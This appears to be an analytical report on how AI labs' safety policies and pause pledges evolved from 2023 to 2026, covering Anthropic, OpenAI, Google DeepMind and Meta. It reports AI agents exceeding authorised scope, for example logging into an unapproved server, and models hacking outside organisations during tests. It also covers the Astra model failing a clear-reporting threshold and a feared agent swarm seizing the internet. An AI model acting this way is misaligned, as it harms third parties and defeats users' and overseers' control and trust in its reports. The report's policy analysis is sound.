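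The promise depended on Anthropic noticing danger in time. Anthropic planned to test a model each time its "effective compute" grew fourfold, a measure that counts better training methods as well as more computing power. It also aimed to make the tests trigger at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Suppose that a model becomes dangerous at 60 units. The tests should then trigger from 10 units on. If the model is tested at 9.9 units and doesn't trigger them, its next test comes at about 40 units, still below 60.

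Anthropic promised that if a model triggered a test and the safeguards were missing, it would stop training and check whether the test had been too cautious. If so, it could write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If not, it could resume only after defining the next safety level and putting that level's security measures in place. If a model had already passed the next level, executives would lock down the weights and consider deleting them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

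### Alone, but not for long

Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* welcomed the British government's support for responsible scaling policies. It said the company was "unilaterally adopting" its own and wanted all frontier developers to have one. Under the 2023 policy, Anthropic could lower a model's safety level if defences improved or dangerous information became widely available, but it could not count other companies' language models as a reason. The policy allowed one exception. Anthropic might loosen its rules substantially, after consulting governments, if, for example, a rogue state were building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, but a commercial rival with poor safeguards would not have qualified.

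The promise placed little burden on Anthropic in 2023, since Claude 2 was only at level 2. Anthropic expected its level 3 rules to become difficult constraints within a year or two.

In a post explaining its later change of policy, Anthropic (2026) said it had hoped the first version would lead staff to treat safeguards as requirements for launching a model and so develop them faster. It also hoped that other companies would introduce similar policies, which might become industry standards or laws. When a model reached a dangerous threshold, Anthropic hoped to use the evidence to persuade governments and competitors to act too. It made the promise alone, although it already suspected that it could not meet the strictest requirements without help, which it hoped governments would be providing by then. Anthropic gave this account three years later, but it fits the 2023 text, which left the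 higher levels undefined.

### The copies

OpenAI followed on 18 December 2023 with a trial version of its own policy. The *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* rated risks as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, and could continue developing only those that scored "high" or below. This was a real stopping rule, but it worked differently from Anthropic's. OpenAI scored a model with its safeguards in place, so a model that was able to explain how to make a weapon but reliably refused to could still be deployed. Anthropic decided whether it could keep training by testing what a model could do without its refusals, because a thief could cheaply train them away. OpenAI dealt with theft separately, by requiring suitable security for any model that scored "high" or "critical" before safeguards.

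Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. The framework defined "critical capability levels" and planned tests to give early warning that a model was approaching them. If a model triggered a warning before the safeguards were ready, the company would pause development or deployment, or take other steps such as running more precise tests.

Days later, at the Seoul summit, 16 companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and xAI signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to decide what level of risk from its models would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below that level. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They made these commitments jointly rather than unilaterally, but did not agree to pause together, so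 if one company stopped, the others could continue.

| Who and when | What the company would stop | When | How it could carry on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | Training and release | A model triggers a test and safeguards are not ready | Finish the safeguards, or show that the test was too cautious |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | Release above "medium", further development above "high" | The score after safeguards is too high | Add safeguards until the score falls |
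| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | Development or release | A model triggers a warning test and safeguards are not ready | Finish the safeguards, or take other steps |
| Seoul signatories, May 2024 | Development and release | The company cannot keep risk below its own limit | Reduce the risk below the limit |

Anthropic, OpenAI and the Seoul signatories all promised to halt if their safeguards fell short. Google DeepMind described a process in which halting was one option. None of these promises was a contract, and each company judged its own test results, so even the strictest rule would have taken effect only if a company declared its own model too dangerous.

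Anthropic claims some credit for rivals' similar policies. In 2026 it repeated Amodei's earlier claim that others had followed within a few months, and named OpenAI and Google DeepMind. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight, so the claim fits OpenAI better. But Anthropic was itself following an outline by ARC Evals, now called METR, and Paul Christiano. When it announced the policy, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with originating the broader framework.

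According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*, ARC Evals helped Anthropic write its policy and published the general outline a few days after Anthropic's version came out. OpenAI's framework had a similar structure to that outline. ARC Evals had also tested GPT-4 before its release, so OpenAI could have got the idea from ARC Evals directly. The British government was also urging companies to adopt such policies. Anthropic showed that a company could publish such a promise and stay in business, which probably made it easier for others to do the same. I think OpenAI's framework was a copy in form, but Anthropic's policy was only one of its possible sources.

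### Exceptions for a careless rival

OpenAI revised its *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. Under the new version, the company does not deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently minimised the risks. If a model under development reaches "Critical", the company must have sufficient safeguards even if it never plans to release the model. The second rule implies that OpenAI has to stop work on such a model if the safeguards are missing.

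But OpenAI also added an exception, under which it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* set four conditions. OpenAI would confirm that the risk had really changed, admit publicly that it was making an adjustment, judge that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception. It also reported that OpenAI had changed testing for a model's ability to spread disinformation from mandatory to voluntary.

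There is a reasonable argument for such an exception. If anyone can already use a rival's unprotected model to plan an attack, OpenAI prevents few attacks by withholding a similar one. OpenAI would also be admitting publicly that it was lowering its standards, so competitors and regulators could argue about the decision.

The exception is more worrying when several companies have one, because the least careful company can then lower the standard for the others. Suppose safeguards are scored from 0 to 10, and Labs A, B and C score 9, 8 and 3. If C releases a dangerous model, A and B could each drop to 4 and still truthfully say they are more protective than C. Each could also argue that its own change added little risk, since C's model was already available.

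Anthropic had included a similar exception before OpenAI did, in a footnote to the second version of its policy in October 2024. Under the footnote, Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor crossed a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards, while acknowledging the danger and pressing the US government to regulate. In February 2025 Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the safeguards in its framework might depend on whether others across the field adopted similar ones. By the spring of 2025, the three leading labs had all made room for weaker safeguards if a rival was careless, a major departure from Anthropic's 2023 position.

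### The dispute of May 2025

In its October 2024 revision, Anthropic also loosened the rules for testing. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) lists several failures from the first year. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. In one field, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold margin, which it did not know how to predict with confidence. Anthropic judged that none of this had made its models much less safe. The revision dropped the fixed margin, extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, and replaced preset tests with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from danger. Anthropic also stopped automatically requiring level 3 safeguards when a model showed early signs of self-copying.

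The bigger argument came in May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with level 3 safeguards. In 2023 it had promised to define level 4, including the tests that would warn of it, before training any level 3 model. On the day of the release, *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, an article in the newsletter Obsolete, pointed out that Anthropic had not published those tests.

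A spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that Anthropic had changed how the levels worked in October 2024. The company later added that its current policy did set capability thresholds for level 4. It also denied that it could rewrite its promises at any time, saying the board has to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic set up to hold it to its mission. Obsolete answered that thresholds without warning tests were less than Anthropic had promised.

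Anthropic had dropped the promise openly but not prominently, in a changelog entry of 31 March 2025. It wrote that it would no longer define each level in advance, because dangerous abilities do not come neatly grouped, and would instead review all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. This is a sensible way to write tests, but it removed a reason to stop. Under the 2023 rules, a company that had a level 3 model but no definition of level 4 could not have continued training.

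A reader of the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked whether Anthropic had technically broken even the original promise, since it was using the safeguards as a precaution and had not concluded that Opus 4 needed them. That is a fair defence, although Anthropic had meant its 2023 tests to trigger early so that it would act before it was certain.

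Another reader pointed to a different change, which the article called "a more significant walkback". About a week before the release, Anthropic had excluded all sophisticated insiders from the attackers that level 3 security had to stop. Previously it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic argued that its worry about biological weapons was that large numbers of people could get past a model's refusals, and that the few employees able to steal the weights added little to this risk. The reasoning is plausible, but Anthropic relaxed the standard just before it first had to comply.

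By May 2025, Anthropic had narrowed its central promise but not withdrawn it. That month's edition of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was still described as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

### Giving up the pledge to pause alone

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated what Anthropic would do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations included having strong evidence that a powerful model would not cause a catastrophe. Anthropic wrote of these recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally."

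Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If careful labs stopped while careless ones continued, the careless ones would determine how fast the technology advanced, and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also found that its thresholds had not given clear warnings of danger. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic had added safeguards anyway, but it could hardly persuade others to act on evidence it found unclear itself.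 Governments had also moved slowly. The highest level of security might be impossible for any company to reach alone, since a report from the research organisation RAND called it "currently not possible". Anthropic wrote that it could have made the higher levels easy to meet by defining them loosely, but that this would have betrayed the policy's purpose.

According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A board member wrote that the new system was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", as Ulysses did so that he could not steer towards the Sirens.

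Anthropic gave competition as its main reason for dropping the pledge in 2026. An obvious objection is that a promise to stop is meant to bind a company even when stopping would be hard. Anthropic knew in 2023 that rivals might be less careful, and it had promised to keep enough money in reserve for a pause. According to the Obsolete article, an AI safety researcher at a leading company said in February 2024 that voluntary rules would work only until labs came close to human-level AI, when competitive pressure would take over.

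The timing strengthens the objection, because Anthropic rewrote its rules just as they were becoming harder to satisfy. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the change, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming hard to rule out confidently that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. It had concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, had not crossed it. Crossing the threshold would not automatically have meant a pause, but Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that the model was not pursuing harmful goals of its own.

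I find Anthropic's argument that stopping alone is dangerous stronger than its argument for dropping the whole commitment. It could still have promised to pause for a fixed period, say three months, which would have reduced its lead but not stopped it from competing.

Anthropic still promises to delay "highly capable" models in some cases, depending on its competitors. Version 3.0 defined these as models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong safety case, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models are careful, it will delay until it is at least as careful as they are.

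Neither promise covers the most likely case. Suppose Anthropic is two months ahead of OpenAI, which has good safeguards, and three months ahead of a third lab, which has poor ones. Anthropic can't claim to be alone in front, because its competitors will soon have models as strong as its own. It also can't claim that all its competitors are careful, because the third lab isn't.

In return, Anthropic must now publish reports on the risks of its models every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the danger from other companies' models, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report, and Anthropic must explain how its rivals compare and what it has done to encourage regulation. An outside expert must review reports on highly capable models if Anthropic has removed important information from the public version. Outsiders may therefore learn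 more about Anthropic's decisions than they did under the old policy, but there is no longer a general rule that requires it to stop.

In April 2026, after comments from readers, Anthropic clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought that was right. The July edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the company "would strongly consider pausing" even where none of its promises applied, but this does not oblige it to pause.

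### Has any lab stopped because of its policy?

There is no public evidence that Anthropic ever paused training because a model triggered its policy. It came closest with the release of Opus 4, when it had the level 3 safeguards ready and introduced them at what it described as reasonable cost. This could be called a success, since the threat of a pause was supposed to make staff finish the safeguards in time, and Anthropic credits the policy with pushing it to build better filters against requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. But it also means the promise was never tested in the harder case of a model that was ready before its safeguards.

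OpenAI's record is harder to interpret. Its rule for "Critical" models could require it to stop development, and it may have made some of its 2026 pauses to comply with that rule. But the first of those pauses followed the attack on Hugging Face, which might well have led a company to stop even without a written policy.

Anthropic delayed the release of advanced AI models in November 2026, nine months after it gave up its promise to pause alone. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei described the delay as proactive. In the essay announcing it, he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

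Rivals did take on some of the ordinary costs of such policies. Anthropic reports that some other companies now pay to build and run filters like its own against biological weapons. OpenAI and the Seoul signatories also committed in writing to halt if safeguards fell short, which would cost much more. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind allowed for exceptions before any of their models was publicly known to have triggered a halt, and Anthropic has since withdrawn its original promise. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. After Anthropic's change, OpenAI therefore had the firmer written rule in one respect, because its duty to have safeguards for a "Critical" model does not lapse when OpenAI loses its lead.

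The companies' frameworks spread furthest through legislation. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI, describes them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Anthropic says governments have begun to require developers to write and publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. A company can publish such a plan without promising to stop while its rivals continue.

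## Did rivals follow when labs withheld their strongest models in 2026?

Anthropic withdrew its pledge to pause alone on 24 February 2026. On the same day, according to a participant in the forum discussion *joanv's Shortform*, it began using a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, inside the company. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Mythos and said it would not release the model to the public.

Anthropic limited access to Mythos because it was worried about the model's skill at breaking into computers. Its security team found that Mythos could discover flaws in every major operating system and web browser and exploit them on request, according to iPress' *Anthropic обмежила доступ до Mythos через кіберризики*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Romero (2026), in *What Happens When AI Gets Too Good at One Thing*, compared this with OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019. He thought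 OpenAI had been unsure what its model could do, while Anthropic held Mythos back because it knew what the model could do.

Anthropic gave selected partners early access to its best model through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. The partners included Amazon, Apple, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, which competes with Anthropic.

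At first, most of the evidence about Mythos came from Anthropic and these partners. The newsletter writer thezvi admitted in *Claude Mythos* that he was taking Anthropic's word. He believed the company because it had publicly demonstrated many bugs, the largest technology firms were cooperating, and a false claim would quickly have backfired.

Anthropic also had self-interested reasons to limit access. Mythos was large and expensive to run, and the company was already struggling to meet demand for its existing products. Keeping the model private also made it harder for Chinese companies to copy it by distillation, which means training their own models on its answers. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser on AI, expected labs to keep more of their best models private for reasons including scarce computing power, competitive advantage and safety. If Anthropic lacked the capacity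 to serve Mythos to everyone in April, it gave up less by withholding it.

### How long did Anthropic's lead last?

In a post on X on 21 October, Amodei argued that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by delaying the release of its Mythos-class models. He wrote that Anthropic first had these models in February but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Releasing the model to everyone would have made more economic sense, he argued. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he was replying to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had criticised Anthropic after one of its draft bills leaked. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a newsletter post by thezvi, reprints Amodei's reply in full.

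The dates support Amodei's account of how long the delay lasted:

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic begins using Mythos internally | 0 |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos and Project Glasswing | 42 |
| 23 April | OpenAI releases GPT-5.5 | 58 |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases a model of the Mythos class to the public | 105 |

But some of those 105 days would have passed even without special caution, because a lab needs time to test a model and prepare it for customers. OpenAI took six months to do this for GPT-4. The nine weeks from 7 April to 9 June are better evidence of restraint, because Anthropic was then serving Mythos to partners and refusing it to everyone else.

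A rival caught up, or nearly did, early in those nine weeks. In May the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported that GPT-5.5 had finished a simulated attack on a computer network in 3 of 10 runs. A newer version of Mythos finished the same attack in 6 of 10. With so few runs, chance could easily produce a difference of that size. The newer version was probably better than the Mythos of early April, so the comparison may overstate the gap when OpenAI released GPT-5.5. The test covers only one kind of task, though, and Mythos may have led for longer in others.

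Outsiders also disagreed about how big the lead had been initially. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis on LessWrong, used Mythos's results to estimate the length of task, measured in human working time, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. It estimated that this length had doubled 2.86 times in the two months since Anthropic's previous top model. At the earlier pace of one doubling every three months, that would have taken more than eight months.

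However, the estimate compares Mythos with earlier Claude models, not with OpenAI's. In *Claude Mythos #3*, thezvi reports that the writer Ramez Naam put the results on a common scale and concluded that Claude had gone from well behind OpenAI's models to narrowly ahead of them. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt questioned whether Naam's analysis meant much. Naam's conclusion is still compatible with the estimate, since a company that starts far behind can make an unusually large jump and end up only slightly ahead.

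Judging by the British test, an early April release would have given Anthropic a clear lead in cyberattack skills for about two weeks, until GPT-5.5 arrived. Amodei's claim of a "several-month" lead is easier to defend if he was counting from February or meant the model's abilities more generally. Either way, by June Anthropic had probably lost most of whatever lead it had.

OpenAI did not match Anthropic's restraint in April. For 47 days, it sold GPT-5.5 while Anthropic kept Mythos from ordinary customers, and some of those customers presumably chose OpenAI as a result. But a model takes months to develop, so OpenAI must have begun work on GPT-5.5 well before Mythos was announced. Without evidence that OpenAI brought the release forward or targeted disappointed Anthropic customers, it appears to have been following its existing plans.

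### What defenders gained

Amodei wrote that "many companies secured their cyber infrastructure" before models with such skills became widely available, but he did not say how many. Anthropic had said in April that Mythos had already found thousands of serious flaws. After a flaw is found, someone has to confirm it, write a fix and distribute it, and then users have to install the update. The number of flaws that went through all these steps before June would be a better measure of what the delay achieved, but neither Anthropic's count of discoveries nor Amodei's post includes it.

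Still, people beyond Anthropic's partners benefited too, because when Microsoft or Apple repairs its operating system, everyone who installs the update is safer. The partners had 16 days before OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and nine weeks before Anthropic opened its own models to the public. Defenders had about six months from the launch of Glasswing until October, when, Constantin reports, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws.

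Anthropic restricted Mythos to chosen partners, but an unauthorised group gained access on the day of the announcement, according to Tech Trenches, a newsletter by a software developer who is sceptical of Anthropic. Restricting access can reduce the number of people able to misuse a model, but each partner's accounts and computers are another place where someone might break in.

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the Mythos class. Mint's *Anthropic’s new fable AI model is met with user backlash over restrictions* reports that if a user raises a sensitive topic such as cybersecurity or bioweapons, Fable displays a notice and passes the conversation to a weaker model. Anthropic said it had invited hackers to get around these safeguards and none had succeeded. The company offered a stronger version, Mythos 5, only to selected customers who already had access to the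 earlier version. Semafor's *Anthropic releases guardrailed version of Mythos for public use* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the difference was "not what the model can do, but what our safeguards will allow".

In June, Anthropic narrowed its restriction from the whole model to certain uses. This lost the company fewer sales but angered some users. Anthropic also made Fable's answers about advanced AI development less useful, so that developers with weaker safeguards could not use them to build dangerous tools. The safety argument is reasonable, but the measure also hinders Anthropic's competitors.

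Semafor also reports that Anthropic priced both new models below the first Mythos. The company may have found a cheaper way to run such models, which would fit the view that it lacked capacity in April, or it may have wanted more customers.

### Restrictions at OpenAI, Google and Meta

OpenAI was already preparing its own restrictions when Anthropic announced Mythos. Axios reported on 9 April, two days after the announcement, that OpenAI was finishing a product with stronger cybersecurity skills and planned to offer it to selected partners. OpenAI had introduced a pilot programme to give defenders such tools first before Anthropic's announcement, so the pilot can't have been a response to it, though OpenAI may have heard about Anthropic's plans through industry gossip.

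GPT-6 Astra is a closer parallel to Mythos. In September OpenAI declared that Astra was its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the model's full cyber capabilities. OpenAI sold the public a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Anthropic had divided its models in much the same way three months earlier, with Fable 5 for the public and Mythos 5 for selected customers.

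OpenAI may have copied that arrangement, but it would have had good reasons to restrict Astra even if Anthropic had sold Mythos to everyone. Its framework required sufficient safeguards for a "Critical" model, and its agents had attacked Hugging Face in July, which made it hard to dismiss the danger as theoretical. OpenAI also gave up less than Anthropic had in April, because it could sell Astra for every other purpose. If it did follow Anthropic, it followed the milder version that Anthropic adopted in June.

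Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and at first restricted access to it, as 9to5Google reported in *Google announces Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026). Less than two weeks earlier, Google had disclosed that Gemini hacked into three companies in May during a test of its cyber skills. The model guessed passwords in one case and found passwords and other credentials in a public repository in the other two, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Google disclosed the attacks only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them.

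Google therefore had evidence from its own models that caution was warranted. As a Glasswing partner, it had also seen how Anthropic's restricted release worked. Limiting the first release to a small group also helps a company that is short of chips, so the restriction alone does not show whether caution or chip supply was decisive. Google did not hold back its new generation of models for long. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

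Meta delayed the launch of one of its Muse models, and in mid-September its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, attributed the delay to safety concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). According to KTVU's timeline, a Muse model had hacked another company during a security test in August, which Meta blamed on a "misconfiguration" that let the model reach the internet. That incident alone could have led Meta to postpone the launch, whether or not a competitor had held back.

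Government pressure may also have affected all three companies. According to thezvi, the White House was racing in April to deal with the threats that Mythos revealed. After the government ordered restrictions on Fable 5 in June, other labs could conclude that if they did not restrict a model with strong cyber skills themselves, the government might, probably at a worse time.

This kind of pressure makes it harder to tell who influenced whom. Anthropic helped to alarm the government by publicising what Mythos could do, and the government's response gave rivals a reason for caution. Anthropic may therefore have influenced OpenAI, Google and Meta even if none of them admired its restraint. The warning about Mythos may have influenced them more than the decision to withhold it, since Anthropic could have given the warning and still sold the model.

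The three companies restricted their models only after finding dangers in them, which is enough to explain most of what they did. Anthropic's example more plausibly affected how they restricted them, especially at OpenAI. Anthropic had shown that a lab could announce its best model, deny most people the dangerous features and still keep its customers.

Rivals also took advantage of some of Anthropic's restrictions. Amodei wrote in his October post that its filters against biological weapons block so many legitimate questions that biologists joke about them. He added that competitors, whom he did not name, sometimes try to win customers by pointing out that their own models are more permissive. He also wrote that, as far as he knew, no other frontier company had followed Anthropic in refusing to sell AI services to companies under Chinese control.

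### OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, halting its rollout on 28 September after the company's researchers raised safety concerns. The model had missed OpenAI's thresholds for authorised scope and clear reporting.

An AI agent that exceeds its authorised scope takes actions its user never approved. For example, an agent given access to one server to repair a company's website might find a password for a second server and log in there to finish the job. The user may have had good intentions, so OpenAI could not have solved the problem by offering the model only to trusted customers. Anthropic could lower the risk from Mythos that way because its main fear in April was that people would use the model to attack others.

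OpenAI had seen this kind of behaviour outside its internal tests, most seriously in the attack on Hugging Face. On the day OpenAI halted the rollout, the research group Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI but said the tactics resembled those of earlier OpenAI agents. With incidents like these in the news, releasing a model that had failed a test for the same behaviour would have been reckless. OpenAI's own findings are therefore enough to explain the halt, and there is little sign that it was following Anthropic.

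OpenAI's rivals did not stop releasing models either. Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, six days before OpenAI halted its rollout, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon two days after the halt. Both launches must have been planned for some time, so neither is good evidence that a competitor rushed to fill the gap. OpenAI soon filled part of the gap with the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol.

Models from Anthropic and Google had also broken into outside organisations during tests that year, so the fault in OpenAI's model may not have been OpenAI's problem alone. If the two companies' newest models were still liable to do this, the case for holding them back was similar, but releasing them was reasonable if the companies had fixed the problem. To know which was true, outsiders would need results from the same test on all three companies' models.

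### Anthropic's hold in November

On 30 November Amodei disclosed that Anthropic was again withholding models from the public. It had "recently paused" the general release of new frontier models and postponed full internal deployment of one of them, according to CNA's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, a Reuters story. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* says the release pause covers "some" frontier models and lasts until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse meet a higher standard.

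That same month, on 9 November, Anthropic had released two other models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Its shares began trading ten days later. Anthropic may have started the hold after releasing them, or it may have kept back newer and stronger models while it updated the existing ones. In either case its customers had something new to buy, and the hold probably hurt it less than withholding Mythos in April, when it kept its best model from most customers for nine weeks.

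Amodei called the delays "costly", Scripps News reports. The delay to internal deployment could hurt Anthropic more than the rest. Anthropic uses its newest models to help build the next ones, so its researchers have less help while a model is held back, which may delay later products too.

In late November, Axios reported widespread concern among Anthropic and OpenAI employees that internal models were advancing too fast to release safely, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), a reprint. Axios relied on unnamed sources, but its report makes it more likely that Anthropic had strong unreleased models and suggests that OpenAI faced a similar choice about whether to release its own.

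The announcement also suited Anthropic. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes that it came amid mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which the company had once counted as its closest ally. Tech Trenches argues that Anthropic's warnings that year kept coinciding with product launches and fundraising, but concedes that it cannot prove anyone planned this. The newsletter also gives a reason not to read too much into that day's jump in the share price. The index provider MSCI was adding Anthropic to its global indexes at the close of trading, so index funds had to buy the stock whatever they thought of the delay.

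Google released the last of its four Gemini 4 models on 18 November, twelve days before Amodei announced Anthropic's hold. Google could not have been responding to the hold, though some people contrasted its pace with Anthropic's restraint. Even after the announcement, the hold would have been hard for a rival to match. News accounts give neither the names of the withheld models nor a date for lifting the hold, so a competitor cannot tell which of its own models would be comparable or how long it would have to wait.

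## What came of the labs' agreement in September 2026 that progress should slow?

On 4 June 2026, three months before the heads of the leading American labs agreed in public that AI was advancing too fast, Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark about AI systems that could one day design their own successors. Favaro and Clark wrote that one lab could pause immediately, but that this "accomplishes much less" than a joint pause. They argued that it would change which company led without starting the wider public deliberation they thought was missing.

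A joint pause would require several well-funded labs in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to check that the others had stopped. Someone would also have to decide what starts the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. Favaro and Clark expected checking to be harder than in nuclear arms control, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and a lab that carried on in secret could take the lead. They wrote that if the means of checking existed, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided other labs near the frontier verifiably did so too. Those means did not exist in June, so the promise did not require Anthropic to slow down then.

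Some readers took the essay as a call to stop. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) described it that way, and noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed to list its shares only days earlier. Participants in *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, replied that wanting the option of a future pause is very different from wanting one now. The day before the essay came out, OpenAI had published a report that argued for a different approach, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

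In July, senior employees of several leading labs signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. They asked the government to support a global effort to slow automated AI research, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026). Their signatures did not commit their employers to anything.

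### What Amodei proposed on 12 September

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind about speed. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next ones. The attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out on Hugging Face in July also alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than that one, could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Other labs, including Anthropic, had had similar but milder incidents, and he thought each of them should act as if the attack had happened to it.

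Amodei had not supported earlier proposals to pause. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked all labs to stop large training runs for six months. Felstead (2026) recalls in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that tens of thousands of people signed the institute's letter, but no lab paused. Amodei thought a pause made little sense then because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that by 2026 an extra year or two of safety research on current models could greatly reduce the risk.

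He proposed three steps, which did not have to happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier lab admits embedded evaluators, who check whether it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models.
- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
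- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Amodei wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He also put a limit on the slowdown, arguing that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead.

Admitting evaluators was the only step Anthropic took without waiting for anyone else, so a rival could match it just by admitting them too.

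### Nine hours of replies

Musk wrote "Dario is right" at about 11 a.m. Eastern time, an hour after Amodei's essay appeared. His support was a surprise because, Berkowitz reports, he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls for a slowdown. At 12:30 p.m. Altman wrote, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and pledged that OpenAI would admit evaluators on the same terms as Anthropic. Hassabis replied at 7 p.m., "The details need working through, but the direction is correct."

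Musk and Hassabis endorsed the proposal, but neither named anything his company would do differently. Altman promised to match Anthropic on evaluators. There is little doubt that Anthropic's commitment prompted his, since he made it within hours and in reply to Amodei. On speed, he only endorsed the proposal, like Musk and Hassabis. Zuckerberg refused. According to ETV Bharat, he implied on 15 September that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down, and pointed to Meta's own delay of a Muse model.

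Altman did announce a costly decision on 12 September. In an interview published that day, he told Fortune that OpenAI would not list its shares in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. But he had given the interview the day before Amodei's essay appeared, so the decision was not a response to it.

### Who went inside the labs

Anthropic first named Accenture, a large consulting firm, to do the evaluation, with its AI business Faculty leading the work. The choice was awkward because, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, the two companies already ran a joint business group, and Anthropic would pay for the evaluation. A group of evaluators had published an open letter arguing that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess.

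Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes closer to what Amodei had promised. By mid-October, six METR researchers had Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as the company's risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report. Anthropic encouraged its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues working on the same risks. It gave up the right to block METR's publications and can ask METR to remove only a few kinds of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can tell the public what kind of material it removed and whether it thought the removal was justified.

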